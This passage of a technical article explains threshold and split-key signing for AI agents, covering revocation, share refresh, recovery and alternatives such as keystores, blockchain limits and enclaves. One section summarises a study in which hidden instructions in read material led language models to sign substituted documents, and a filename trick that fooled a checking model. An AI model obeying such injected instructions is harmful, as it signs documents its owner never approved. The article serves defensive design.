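Revoking an ordinary certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to someone, is slower than withdrawing a share, because everyone who verifies signatures has to check a list of revoked certificates. *Practical Signing Right Revocation* notes that a verifier who wants current information must fetch the list for every signature, which can be too much work. Some software never checks for revocation, such as the old Netscape browser and the Windows NT system for verifying signed programs that Boneh, Ding and Tsudik describe in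 *Fine-grained Control of Security Capabilities*. Withdrawing a share works even with such software, because only the signing side changes.

Blockchains have no list of revoked keys for ordinary wallets, so an owner whose whole key has been stolen has to move all the assets to a wallet with a new key before the thief takes them.

Withdrawing a share saves even more work when the key is used to prove identity. *Proactive Two-Party Signatures for User Authentication* (Nicolosi, Krohn and colleagues, 2003) presents a login system in which a user registers one public key with many organisations and shares the private key with a single server. After a theft, the user changes her password and the key shares on that server, and doesn't have to update her other accounts. The server's log shows which machines the thief reached, including any where the user had forgotten she had an account. An agent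 that logs in to thirty services could use the same arrangement.

Withdrawal doesn't cancel anything the co-signer has already signed, such as the standing permission that Binance took almost four hours to revoke. Boneh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because nobody can escape a contract by "losing" her key after signing it. But if an attacker took over the agent at noon and withdrawal came at 3 p.m., the contracts and software updates the attacker had signed in between look as genuine as those signed that morning. The owner has to find them in the co-signer's log and warn the recipients.

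A co-signer that receives only a hash of each message may not be able to withdraw signing power completely. Boneh and colleagues could not prove that a revoked user stays unable to sign in this case. Before being cut off, the user could send the co-signer specially chosen numbers in place of hashes, and later combine the replies into a signature on a new message.

With a 2-of-2 key, withdrawing the agent's share also locks the owner out unless she has a backup of that share. The co-signer should therefore reject the agent's login but keep its own share, because the owner needs both it and the backup to sign. If the co-signer deletes its share, she permanently loses access to the money.

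### Refreshing the shares

In share refresh, one party adds a random number to its share and the other subtracts the same number. In the RSA example, the agent held 1000 and the co-signer 1753. If the agent adds 400 and the co-signer subtracts it, the shares become 1400 and 1353:

| Combination | Sum | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Old shares, 1000 and 1753 | 2753 | Yes |
| New shares, 1400 and 1353 | 2753 | Yes |
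| Agent's old share and co-signer's new one, 1000 and 1353 | 2353 | No |
| Agent's new share and co-signer's old one, 1400 and 1753 | 3153 | No |

For the hash 2790, the new partial signatures are 2853 and 723. Their product leaves a remainder of 65 when divided by 3233, so the signature is the same as before. A thief who copied the agent's old share would compute 1904. Combining that with the co-signer's 723 gives 2567, and 2567^17 leaves a remainder of 341 instead of 2790, so verification fails.

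If the thief learned the 400, they could make the old share work again, so the parties have to choose the number at random from a huge range and send it over an encrypted connection. An attacker who is still on the agent's machine will see the new share, so the owner should clean or replace the machine before refreshing the shares.

Replacing the shares of a Schnorr key takes only one message, in which one party sends the other a random number. Nicolosi and colleagues note that RSA is less efficient because it requires much larger shares. With a Schnorr key on an elliptic curve, sums of shares wrap around at a public number. The equivalent number for RSA would reveal the private key, so the parties must instead hide the key with random numbers from a wider range.

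For a 2-of-3 key, the parties add points on a random line through zero to their shares, which leaves the secret unchanged. Take the earlier shares of 11, 81 and 50, modulo 101. Adding 20, 40 and 60 turns them into 31, 20 and 9. The agent and the co-signer still get the secret, 2 × 31 − 20 = 42, but the agent's old share and the co-signer's new one give 2 × 11 − 20 = 2. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* uses the same method for ML-DSA keys. In practice, every party contributes its own line so that nobody knows the total.

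### Erasing old shares in time

*Key Refresh*, a page in Silence Laboratories' wallet software documentation, describes the previous shares as invalid after a refresh. The two old shares still add up to the private key, though neither works with a new share. Anyone who finds 1000 in an old backup of the agent's machine and 1753 in an old backup of the co-signer's can add them to get the key, 2753, however many refreshes have happened since. Both parties must therefore erase their old shares, including the copies in backups.

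Refresh also fails if a thief gets both shares between one refresh and the next. Someone who copies 1000 on Tuesday and 1753 on Friday has the whole key, and a refresh on Saturday doesn't change that key. Nicolosi and colleagues proved their scheme secure against repeated break-ins at both parties, as long as an honest refresh comes between a break-in at one and a break-in at the other. If the two thefts are ten days apart, a refresh every 30 days has about a one-in-three chance of falling between them, and a weekly refresh always does. An owner who can't rule out that someone has both shares needs a new key.

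Erasing too early is also dangerous. Suppose the agent saves 1400 and deletes 1000, but the co-signer crashes and restarts with its old share, 1753. The shares now add up to 3153, and nobody can sign unless one of the machines still has a record of the 400. *Pivot* (2026), a design for splitting a related kind of secret among servers, keeps the old shares in use until the servers have accepted a common certificate for the new ones. The servers then erase the old shares and everything they exchanged during the refresh. Every request carries its period number, so the servers can't mix old and new shares. An agent and a co-signer could follow the same order and make a test signature before erasing anything.

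After a refresh, a spare share left in a drawer no longer works with the new shares. In the 2-of-3 example, the old spare and the co-signer's new share give 61 instead of 42. *Refresh When You Wake Up* (Kondi, Magri and colleagues, 2019) describes a refresh for wallets that lets offline devices update their shares later. The online devices must agree on when to delete their old shares, which the slides for that work, *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, call "unanimous erasure".

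A dishonest participant may try to sabotage the procedure. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) describes an attack called Forget-and-Forgive on the protocol that hands out new shares. Trail of Bits warns that the flaw that let one participant raise the number of shares needed to sign could also make a key permanently unrecoverable during such a change. Such sabotage adds little risk with a 2-of-2 key, since either party can already destroy the key by deleting its share. It matters more with a 2-of-3 key, which is supposed to survive the loss of any one share.

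### Recovering from a lost share

With a 2-of-2 key and no backup, one failed disk at either party is enough to lock the $50,000 wallet forever.

Backing up the agent's share is the easiest protection against losing it. A thief who finds the backup still needs the co-signer, so the owner should store the agent's login somewhere else. She must also replace the backup after every share refresh.

Encrypting the backup with a password helps only if the thief can't check guesses offline. If the file holds only an encrypted random share, every wrong password produces another plausible random number. Buldas and colleagues protect the phone's share this way. The protection is lost if the file also contains the agent's public point *x*₁*G* or a checksum, because the thief can test each guess against either one.

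The owner could also use a second co-signer. Boneh and colleagues allow several co-signers under one public key by splitting the private key differently for each. The agent might use 1000 with the first co-signer, which holds 1753, and 600 with the second, which holds 2153. The agent stores one secret and calculates both of its numbers from it. The co-signers can't work out the agent's numbers even if they collude. But an attacker who controls the agent can choose the more careless co-signer, or spend $100 a day through each. The owner also has to withdraw the agent's access at both.

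A third share makes recovery possible without backup copies of the first two. *Provably Unforgeable Threshold EdDSA* describes a wallet shared by a user, a custodian and a recovery service that is normally offline. If the user loses her share, the other two can restore her access. Together they could also take her money, and so could a thief who convinces both that he is the user. An owner who keeps the third share herself avoids this risk but has another share to protect.

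If a share is lost, the two remaining holders can calculate it from their own. In the example with 81 and 50, the agent's share was 2 × 81 − 50 = 112, which is 11 modulo 101. But a computer that has both numbers can also calculate the key. The two holders are safer signing a transfer to a new wallet, or using a protocol that issues new shares without bringing the old ones together. They should treat a missing laptop as stolen and make sure its share no longer works.

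A service that offers to reset an account can replace a forgotten login, but with a real 2-of-2 key it can't recreate a share it never had. A company that promises to restore the wallet after the owner has lost everything must have access to the whole key or to enough shares to rebuild it. A criminal who impersonates the owner may then persuade the company's help desk to restore the wallet for him. If the company first waits a few days and alerts all the owner's devices, she has time to object, as long as the agent can't read or delete the alerts.

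### Changing the co-signer

A co-signer may close, triple its prices or refuse to serve the owner. If the key is 2-of-2 and she has no other way to sign, she has little bargaining power, because paying almost any fee below $50,000 is better than losing the wallet.

Key export lets an owner who has both shares add 1000 and 1753 to get the whole key, 2753, and sign without the co-signer. Anyone who has broken into the computer she uses can then sign too. Splitting the key again afterwards doesn't restore the protection, because a copy of 2753 still works. She should do the export on a clean computer, create a new split key with another co-signer, and move the money there immediately. If the agent can request an export, an attacker who controls the agent can get the whole key with one request.

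If the old co-signer cooperates, the owner doesn't have to rebuild the key. The old co-signer sends its share, 1753, to the new co-signer over an encrypted connection. The agent and the new co-signer then refresh their shares to 1400 and 1353, and the agent erases 1000. Even if the old co-signer keeps 1753, that share no longer combines with either current share to form the key. Nicolosi and colleagues note that without the refresh, the old holder could keep its share and still be able to use it.

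MacKenzie and Reiter (2001), in *Delegation of cryptographic servers for capture-resilient devices*, extended their design for stolen laptops to let the laptop appoint new servers. Their example is a traveller who wants her laptop to use a server in the country she is visiting, or a token in her pocket. In Lucent Technologies' patent application for the technique, *Methods and apparatus for delegation of cryptographic servers for capture-resilient devices*, a server that already has authority must approve any new one, after checking the user's password and a list of permitted servers that the laptop's owner set up at the start. The laptop can drop a server without anyone's consent.

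Delegation makes a key harder to withdraw because a thief who has the laptop and the password can move from one permitted server to the next, so the owner has to disable the key at all of them. A hijacked agent that stores its own password could do the same. Reiter, Samar and Wang (2003) proposed a protocol that coordinates the servers to solve this problem. For an agent, the co-signer could also require the owner's approval from her phone before it delegates to another server.

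None of this helps if the co-signer has already disappeared, because it can't consent to its replacement. The owner has to prepare for this before she deposits money, for example by keeping a third share that she can use with the agent's share to sign. If the key controls a wallet, she can then move the assets to a new key. Handing the third share to a new co-signer is more useful when the key signs software, because customers' machines can keep using the same public key.

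### Agents that restart or run as many copies

An agent is a program, so its operator can stop it, restore it from a backup or run many copies of it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) argues that nobody can properly audit an agent or trust it with funds if they can't tell it from a copy. In its experiment, the private key determined the weights of each agent's small neural network. An agent ran for 2.36 days on a test blockchain and survived two restarts without the blockchain rejecting a step. Agents with different keys diverged, but one with the same key showed no difference. The key can therefore confirm that a restarted agent is the same one, but it can't distinguish a restart from a copy.

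If all twenty copies use one share and one login, nobody can tell from the co-signer's log which copy requested a payment, and withdrawing access from one stops them all. Giving each copy its own share solves both problems. The first copy might hold 1000, with 1753 as the co-signer's matching share, and the second might hold 600, with 2153 as the match. The public key stays the same. To withdraw the second copy's access, the co-signer deletes 2153, and the other copies keep working.

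The daily limit has to cover all the copies together, because twenty separate limits of $100 would let an attacker who controlled the shared software spend $2,000 a day. The co-signer should also ask the owner before it accepts a new copy. Otherwise a hijacked agent could register several and keep signing through them after the owner had withdrawn the original. If an agent exists for only one task, the co-signer can delete its matching share after an hour, so that any share left on an old disk becomes useless without anyone having to revoke it.

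Smart-ID, the Estonian signing service, can detect unauthorised copies of the phone's share. According to Buldas and colleagues, the phone and the server agree on a new random value at each signature, and the phone must present it with the next request. If a thief signs with a copied share, the value on the real phone becomes out of date. When the phone next sends a valid request with the old value, the server detects that two copies exist and blocks the account. The phone can also send dummy requests at regular intervals, which limits how long a thief can go undetected.

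*Universally Composable Server-Supported Signatures for Smartphones*, by Snetkov, Vakarjuk and Laud, describes a flaw that a researcher named Sarr found in the original version. The phone chose the random value, so a thief could restore the old value and get more guesses at the PIN. The live service no longer has this flaw. The paper also proves that in the improved design no new signatures are possible once both the thief and the real phone have made a request.

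An agent that signs 200 times a day at even intervals would expose a copy within about seven minutes of the copy's first use. The thief could still spend the automatic allowance in that time, and the check can't detect an attacker who works through the original agent, since there is no second copy. The check also raises false alarms when an agent is restored from a backup, because the restored agent presents an old value and looks exactly like a clone. The owner should therefore register it as a new copy with a new share.

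Two copies restored from the same saved state may also use the same nonce for different signatures, which would reveal the agent's share to the co-signer. Each copy should therefore collect fresh randomness from its machine before signing.

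## Would separate keys, protected hardware or built-in limits do the same job?

Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson (2002), in *On the value of threshold signatures*, questioned whether anyone needs to split an agent's key. They proposed giving each agent its own complete key and having the recipient require several signatures. Their agents were mobile agents, programs that a user sent to run on other companies' computers and find the best price for something. Any of those computers might be dishonest, so the user had much the same problem as someone who runs an AI agent on an untrusted server.

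Several simpler arrangements work about as well as a split key against an attacker who controls only the agent. They differ more in what happens when someone breaks into the signer and in what the recipient has to support.

### Separate keys that expire quickly

In the 2002 proposal, the user makes a key pair for each agent and signs a certificate for each public key. The certificate states what the key is for, when it expires (usually very soon) and how many signatures the recipient should demand, a number called *k*. A merchant who receives an order then verifies

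- the user's own certificate, which a certification authority has signed
- the certificates of *k* agents
- the signatures of those *k* agents.

That makes 2*k* + 1 verifications, or five for an agent and a co-signer. An ordinary computer does this in less than a millisecond. The signers never exchange messages that depend on their private keys, so flaws like BitForge and TSSHOCK can't occur. The merchant can also keep the signatures as evidence of which agents took part.

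Certificate expiry provides some of the same protection as share refresh. If each certificate lasts one day, a key stolen on Monday is useless by Wednesday. But the owner's main key has to sign new certificates every day, so she has to keep it both safe and within reach.

Short-lived keys are awkward for contracts, because a court that examines a signature a year later needs proof that the agent signed before the certificate expired. Borselius and colleagues suggest using a timestamping service, or having the computer that ran the agent add the date and its own signature. They also suggest using 512-bit RSA keys to save effort, but these are no longer safe, since anyone can factor a number of that size within hours on rented computers.

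The main drawback is that the recipient has to cooperate, whereas a split key produces one ordinary signature. Buldas and colleagues made this a design goal for Smart-ID, whose signatures pass standard RSA checks. Borselius and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold scheme they used for comparison also produces an ordinary signature. They note that threshold signatures usually hide which parties signed, but expect most agent owners to want to know which parties signed.

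They found the merchant's workload roughly equal under both schemes, because in their scenario the merchant collects the partial signatures and checks each one. An agent and a co-signer combine their partial signatures beforehand, so the recipient verifies one signature, or two if it also checks a certificate, instead of five.

If a customer's machine accepts software updates signed with one particular key, separate keys won't work until somebody changes the software on that machine. Bitcoin can require signatures from several keys, but an ordinary Ethereum account accepts only one, so the owner would have to move her money to an account controlled by a program, like the one Bybit used. Anyone can then see on the blockchain how many signers there are and which keys signed. This helps investigators after a theft but also helps thieves choose targets.

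### Signatures that carry their own limits

An attacker who takes over enough signers can sign anything, whether the signers hold separate keys or shares of one key. Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson calculated in *On Mobile Agent Based Transactions in Moderately Hostile Environments* that, with *n* agents and *k* votes needed, an attacker must corrupt *k* agents to force a purchase and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. With five agents and a threshold of three, both numbers are three. They also point out that a plain threshold key contains no spending limits, so three colluding hosts could sign any document they liked.

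Undetachable signatures build the limits into what the agent can sign. The original scheme, by Sander and Tschudin, turned out to be insecure, but a later version based on RSA appears to be sound. It can use the RSA key from the earlier example, with *n* = 3233, *e* = 17 and *d* = 2753:

1. The owner writes a rule, such as "office supplies, at most $50". Suppose its hash is 2790. She signs the hash and gets 65.
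2. She gives the agent the rule and the number 65, but not the private key, 2753.
3. A shop offers paper for $30. Suppose the hash of the offer is 3. The agent computes 65³ mod 3233 = 3053, which is the signature.
4. The recipient checks that 3053^17 and 2790³ leave the same remainder, 296. It also reads the rule and checks that the offer complies.

With keys and hashes of realistic size, an attacker who copies the 65 can't use it to sign under a different rule, such as "anything, at most $50,000", because only the owner can sign that rule's hash. But the attacker can still accept an overpriced offer that satisfies the original rule, or a hundred offers when the owner wanted one. *Undetachable threshold signatures* combines this method with a threshold scheme, in which several agents must agree to each purchase.

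The same effect is possible without special mathematics. Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson (2002), in *A pragmatic alternative to undetachable signatures*, put the owner's rules in the certificate for the agent's key. The recipient performs three verifications and checks the transaction against the rules. An owner could certify a split key's public key in the same way.

All of these limits depend on the recipient to check them. A dishonest shop won't, so a bank or a court has to check them later, perhaps after the money has gone. On a blockchain, however, the network can check the limits before it moves any money.

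### TON's agent wallets and prepaid balances

Blockport's *TON launches self-custodial agent wallets for AI finance* (2026) reports that developers for the TON blockchain released a wallet standard for AI agents on 28 April 2026. TON's documentation, *Agentic wallet contracts*, describes a "split-key architecture", although no key is split. Each wallet is a program on the blockchain that stores the owner's address and the agent's public key. The agent creates its own key pair and signs payments alone. The owner can withdraw the money at any time, replace the agent's key, or set it to zero to disable the agent.

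Either party can therefore move the money without the other, whereas a 2-of-2 split key requires both. A hijacked agent can empty a TON wallet before the owner reacts. TON tells users to deposit only what they can afford to lose, and warns that the wallet is a preview whose code nobody has formally audited. But the owner can always recover what is left without the agent's help. With a 2-of-2 key, she can do that only if she has a backup of the agent's share.

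Cobo's agent wallet, launched in the same month, does use joint signing (The Block, *Singapore-based Cobo launches agentic wallet with guardrails for AI-led onchain execution*, 2026).

A TON wallet is in effect a prepaid balance, and a user can get the same arrangement with two ordinary wallets on any network. *Using MCP with Web3*, a Google Cloud article (Delaroche, 2025), describes an agent with full control of whatever the user sends to its wallet. The agent may trade badly or misuse the money, and a company that hosts many such agents becomes a target for thieves. For most other transactions, Delaroche recommends that the agent only draft the transaction and the user sign it in her own wallet.

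Suppose the owner of the small business tops up her agent's wallet to $100 every morning and signs larger payments herself. An attacker can then take the same amount as he could with a co-signer that signs for up to $100 a day. But without the co-signer's recipient list, he can send the money to his own address. The top-up also takes the owner a few seconds each day. If she has a program do it, that program needs a key to the main wallet, and she has to protect the program too.

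### Limits written into a blockchain account

A program on the blockchain can restore the limit on recipients. Suppose the owner's USDC is in an account that lets her agent send up to $100 in any 24 hours, and only to six listed addresses. The agent signs a request to pay the hosting company $40. The account's program makes the payment only if the signature is valid for the agent's public key, the company's address is on the list, and the $40 brings the agent's spending over the past 24 hours to no more than $100. Otherwise the transaction fails.

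Every computer that validates the blockchain runs the contract's checks, so there is no signing service that an attacker could break into or that could go offline. Delaroche mentions such a contract as one way to control what an agent does with the funds it receives.

The program can use only data on the blockchain. It can't read an invoice or query a second model about whether an order looks suspicious, though it can require the owner's signature above a certain amount. Its rules are public and apply to one network, and each check adds to the transaction fee. A bug in the program or the theft of keys that can change it could expose the whole balance. The Bybit thieves emptied a wallet by getting its signers to replace its program.

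If an agent only pays a few suppliers on one network, an account like this does most of what a co-signer would do. It doesn't help an agent that signs contracts, logs in to websites or decrypts messages, because those actions don't pass through a blockchain that could enforce the limits.

### A whole key that the agent can't reach

The most direct alternative is to keep the whole key away from the agent, in a signer that checks each request against the owner's rules. As with a split key, an attacker who controls the agent can then get only what the signer approves.

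The signer can keep the key in a hardware keystore, a chip or device that computes signatures internally and never releases the key. But an attacker can misuse the key without stealing it, by tricking the agent that signs with it. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio of Huawei tested this by hiding instructions in material that three language models read while using a signing tool, mostly to make the models sign the wrong document. With the keystore in place but no rule checks, the models signed a substituted document in 22.2% of 72 trials.

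Without the full system, 18.1% of the attacks succeeded across all 144 trials, which included trials where the key was in an ordinary file and the attacker tried to make the model reveal it. With the full system, no attacks succeeded, and the models completed all 20 legitimate tasks they attempted.

In the most important check, the owner registers the hash of the exact document she wants signed before the agent reads anything from outside, and the signer refuses everything else. This guarantees the 0% result, but only if the document already exists. If it doesn't, the system asks a person. In the attack tests for that case, the requests timed out unanswered, so the tests didn't measure whether people would have spotted the fraud.

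Sambrook and Sovio also had a language model compare the file's name with the owner's request. It blocked all 60 substitutions when the attacker's file had an unrelated name, and none of 60 when the file was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt".

Signing took about 10 milliseconds with a software imitation of a keystore and 350 with a real chip, and the model's check added about a second. That is similar to the time joint signing takes with a distant co-signer. The prototype supports RSA and an elliptic curve that ordinary Ethereum accounts don't use, so it is better suited to signing code and documents than cryptocurrency transactions.

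*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a similar design for agents that log in to online services. A program separate from the agent holds a different hardware-protected key for each service. The owner signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions and an expiry date, using a passkey, the kind of key people use to log in to websites from their phones. Routine requests within the mandate go through automatically, while risky ones need the owner's approval by phone. The software that runs the agent, not the language model, supplies the website's address, so a fake site can't obtain a login for the real one. The program also keeps a signed, linked record of every request.

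Ganesan applied the design to five real incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained two. In one, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Under this design, those machines would have had no credential files to collect. Ganesan was judging his own design, and he hasn't built a full version or measured anything. Services would also have to accept the new kind of login.

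*AESP*, a payment protocol by Wang, applies eight rules before signing. They cover the amount, time of day, recipient, network, type of action, first payments, minimum balance and total budget. The software has 208 tests of its functions, but Wang has not yet run the planned experiments on attacks and delay. The planned attacks include about 50 requests that satisfy every rule individually, such as a rapid series of payments that uses up the daily allowance within minutes.

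If several policies apply to an agent, a payment has to satisfy only one of them, so a single carelessly written policy can allow payments that the strict ones would block.

An owner can also rent a signing service. In a reply to *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, one forum member recommends cloud services such as Amazon's, which keep the key and sign on request under access rules. The member adds that a thief who broke into such a service would find only encrypted keys. Encrypting the keys doesn't stop a thief who has the agent's login.

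In all of these designs, the signer can use the whole key on its own, so an attacker who takes over the signer can sign anything. If the key is in a hardware keystore, the attacker can sign only until the owner regains control, but an attacker who can copy the key can keep signing indefinitely. With a split key, taking over the signer is not enough to produce a signature. This matters most when the signer is a company with many customers.

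### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is meant to let the owner put a key on a server without trusting the server's operator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software inside. The owner checks the report and then sends the key. Intel's older SGX protects part of one application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which can hold the agent, its rules and its key. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel is dropping SGX in favour of TDX, with support for existing systems into the early 2030s.

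An agent inside an enclave can still read a poisoned web page, so the enclave doesn't prevent prompt injection. It may not stop a dishonest operator either. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result. While a machine computes a signature, it looks up values in a table, and they could recognise which entries it used. That revealed the signature's nonce, which let them calculate the private key.

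Chuang and colleagues extracted ECDSA signing keys from a protected AMD machine in this way. They also extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its attestations, which let them produce valid attestation reports for unprotected software.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues went further in *DDRop*, using a device that makes the server discard changes to its memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. They used it to forge attestations on Intel's TDX, but its effect on AMD was more limited. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device costs under $200 and takes only brief physical access to install, though the attacker must also control the server's software. No simple software patch can fix the weakness. Intel and AMD say their products don't promise protection against physical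 attacks.

Some attacks need no physical access:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret behind attestations on the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP. A patch has since closed the initial route, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology.
- *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026, lets privileged software on the host read data from AMD's protected virtual machines.
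- Mior, disclosed in the same week, can also change a machine's memory and fake its attestation, as Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, explains. The attacker needs control of the software that runs the virtual machines and of the server's BIOS, the program that starts it up.

Even a genuine attestation may mislead the owner. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker could divert a connection so that the owner verified a legitimate server but sent her data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

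Most of these attacks require control of the server or physical access to it, which its operator has and an outside intruder usually doesn't. An enclave therefore adds useful protection when the owner already trusts the server's operator. It is a poor solution to the problem in the Ethereum forum post, where the owner has no strong reason to trust the server. Chuang and colleagues point to deployments that now verify whether a machine is in a secure data centre, but the owner must then trust whoever runs the data centre.

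Putting one key share in the enclave instead of the whole key limits the damage if someone breaks it.

### Copies that must agree, and proof of the right program

*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* proposes two more ways to make the agent itself trustworthy. One is to require several copies of the agent to agree before they sign jointly. The copies share a weakness to prompt injection, and running them multiplies the computing bill. Even uncompromised copies may disagree, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

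The other proposal uses a SNARK, a short mathematical proof that a particular program produced a particular result. The user publishes a commitment to the agent's code, and the server attaches a proof to every transaction it requests. The user's phone holds the whole key and signs only if the proof is valid. A reply suggests dropping the key and having a program on the blockchain check the proof.

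An attacker who replaced the agent's software couldn't produce a valid proof. But the post says proofs for the most advanced models are still very hard to compute, and suggests proving only selected parts of the agent's logic. A hijacked agent whose model hasn't been replaced would still pass the check. If the genuine model reads a forged invoice and decides to pay it, the proof correctly confirms that the genuine model made the decision.

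### What each arrangement leaves an attacker

The table leaves out the two forum proposals, which are not yet practical for most owners. "Signer" means whoever must approve or can override the agent's payments, including the owner.

| Arrangement | Attacker gains from the agent alone | Attacker gains from the signer alone | Recipient must support | Do records show who signed? | Main running cost |
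|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split key, 2-of-2 | Whatever the co-signer approves | Nothing | One ordinary signature | Only the co-signer's log | The co-signing service |
| Separate keys, both required | Whatever the other signer approves | Nothing | Several signatures | Yes | Managing keys and certificates, or higher network fees |
| TON agent wallet | The wallet's balance | The balance, with the owner's key | TON's wallet program | Yes | Top-ups |
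| Prepaid ordinary wallet | The balance | The main wallet, with the owner's key | One ordinary signature | Yes, because each wallet has its own address | Top-ups |
| Limits in a blockchain account | What the limits allow | Everything, with the owner's key | A network that runs such programs | Yes | Network fees |
| Whole key behind a rule-checking signer | Whatever the signer approves | Everything | One ordinary signature for payments, but a new login method for the Agent Authenticator | Only the signer's log | Running and protecting the signer |
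| Agent and whole key in an enclave | What the enclave's rules allow, or everything if it has none | Everything, if someone breaks the enclave | One ordinary signature | Only the enclave's log | Suitable servers and prompt security updates |

Of these arrangements, only a split key and separate keys stay secure if an attacker breaks into the signer. Separate keys are the better choice if the recipient accepts several signatures, because the software is simpler and the signatures show who signed.

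Splitting a key helps when the recipient accepts only one key and the owner doesn't want any single machine to be able to use it alone. Examples include an ordinary Ethereum account, a software-update key that thousands of machines already trust, and a login registered with thirty services. Splitting also helps with decryption, because with separate keys everyone who writes to the owner would have to encrypt each message twice, once for each key.
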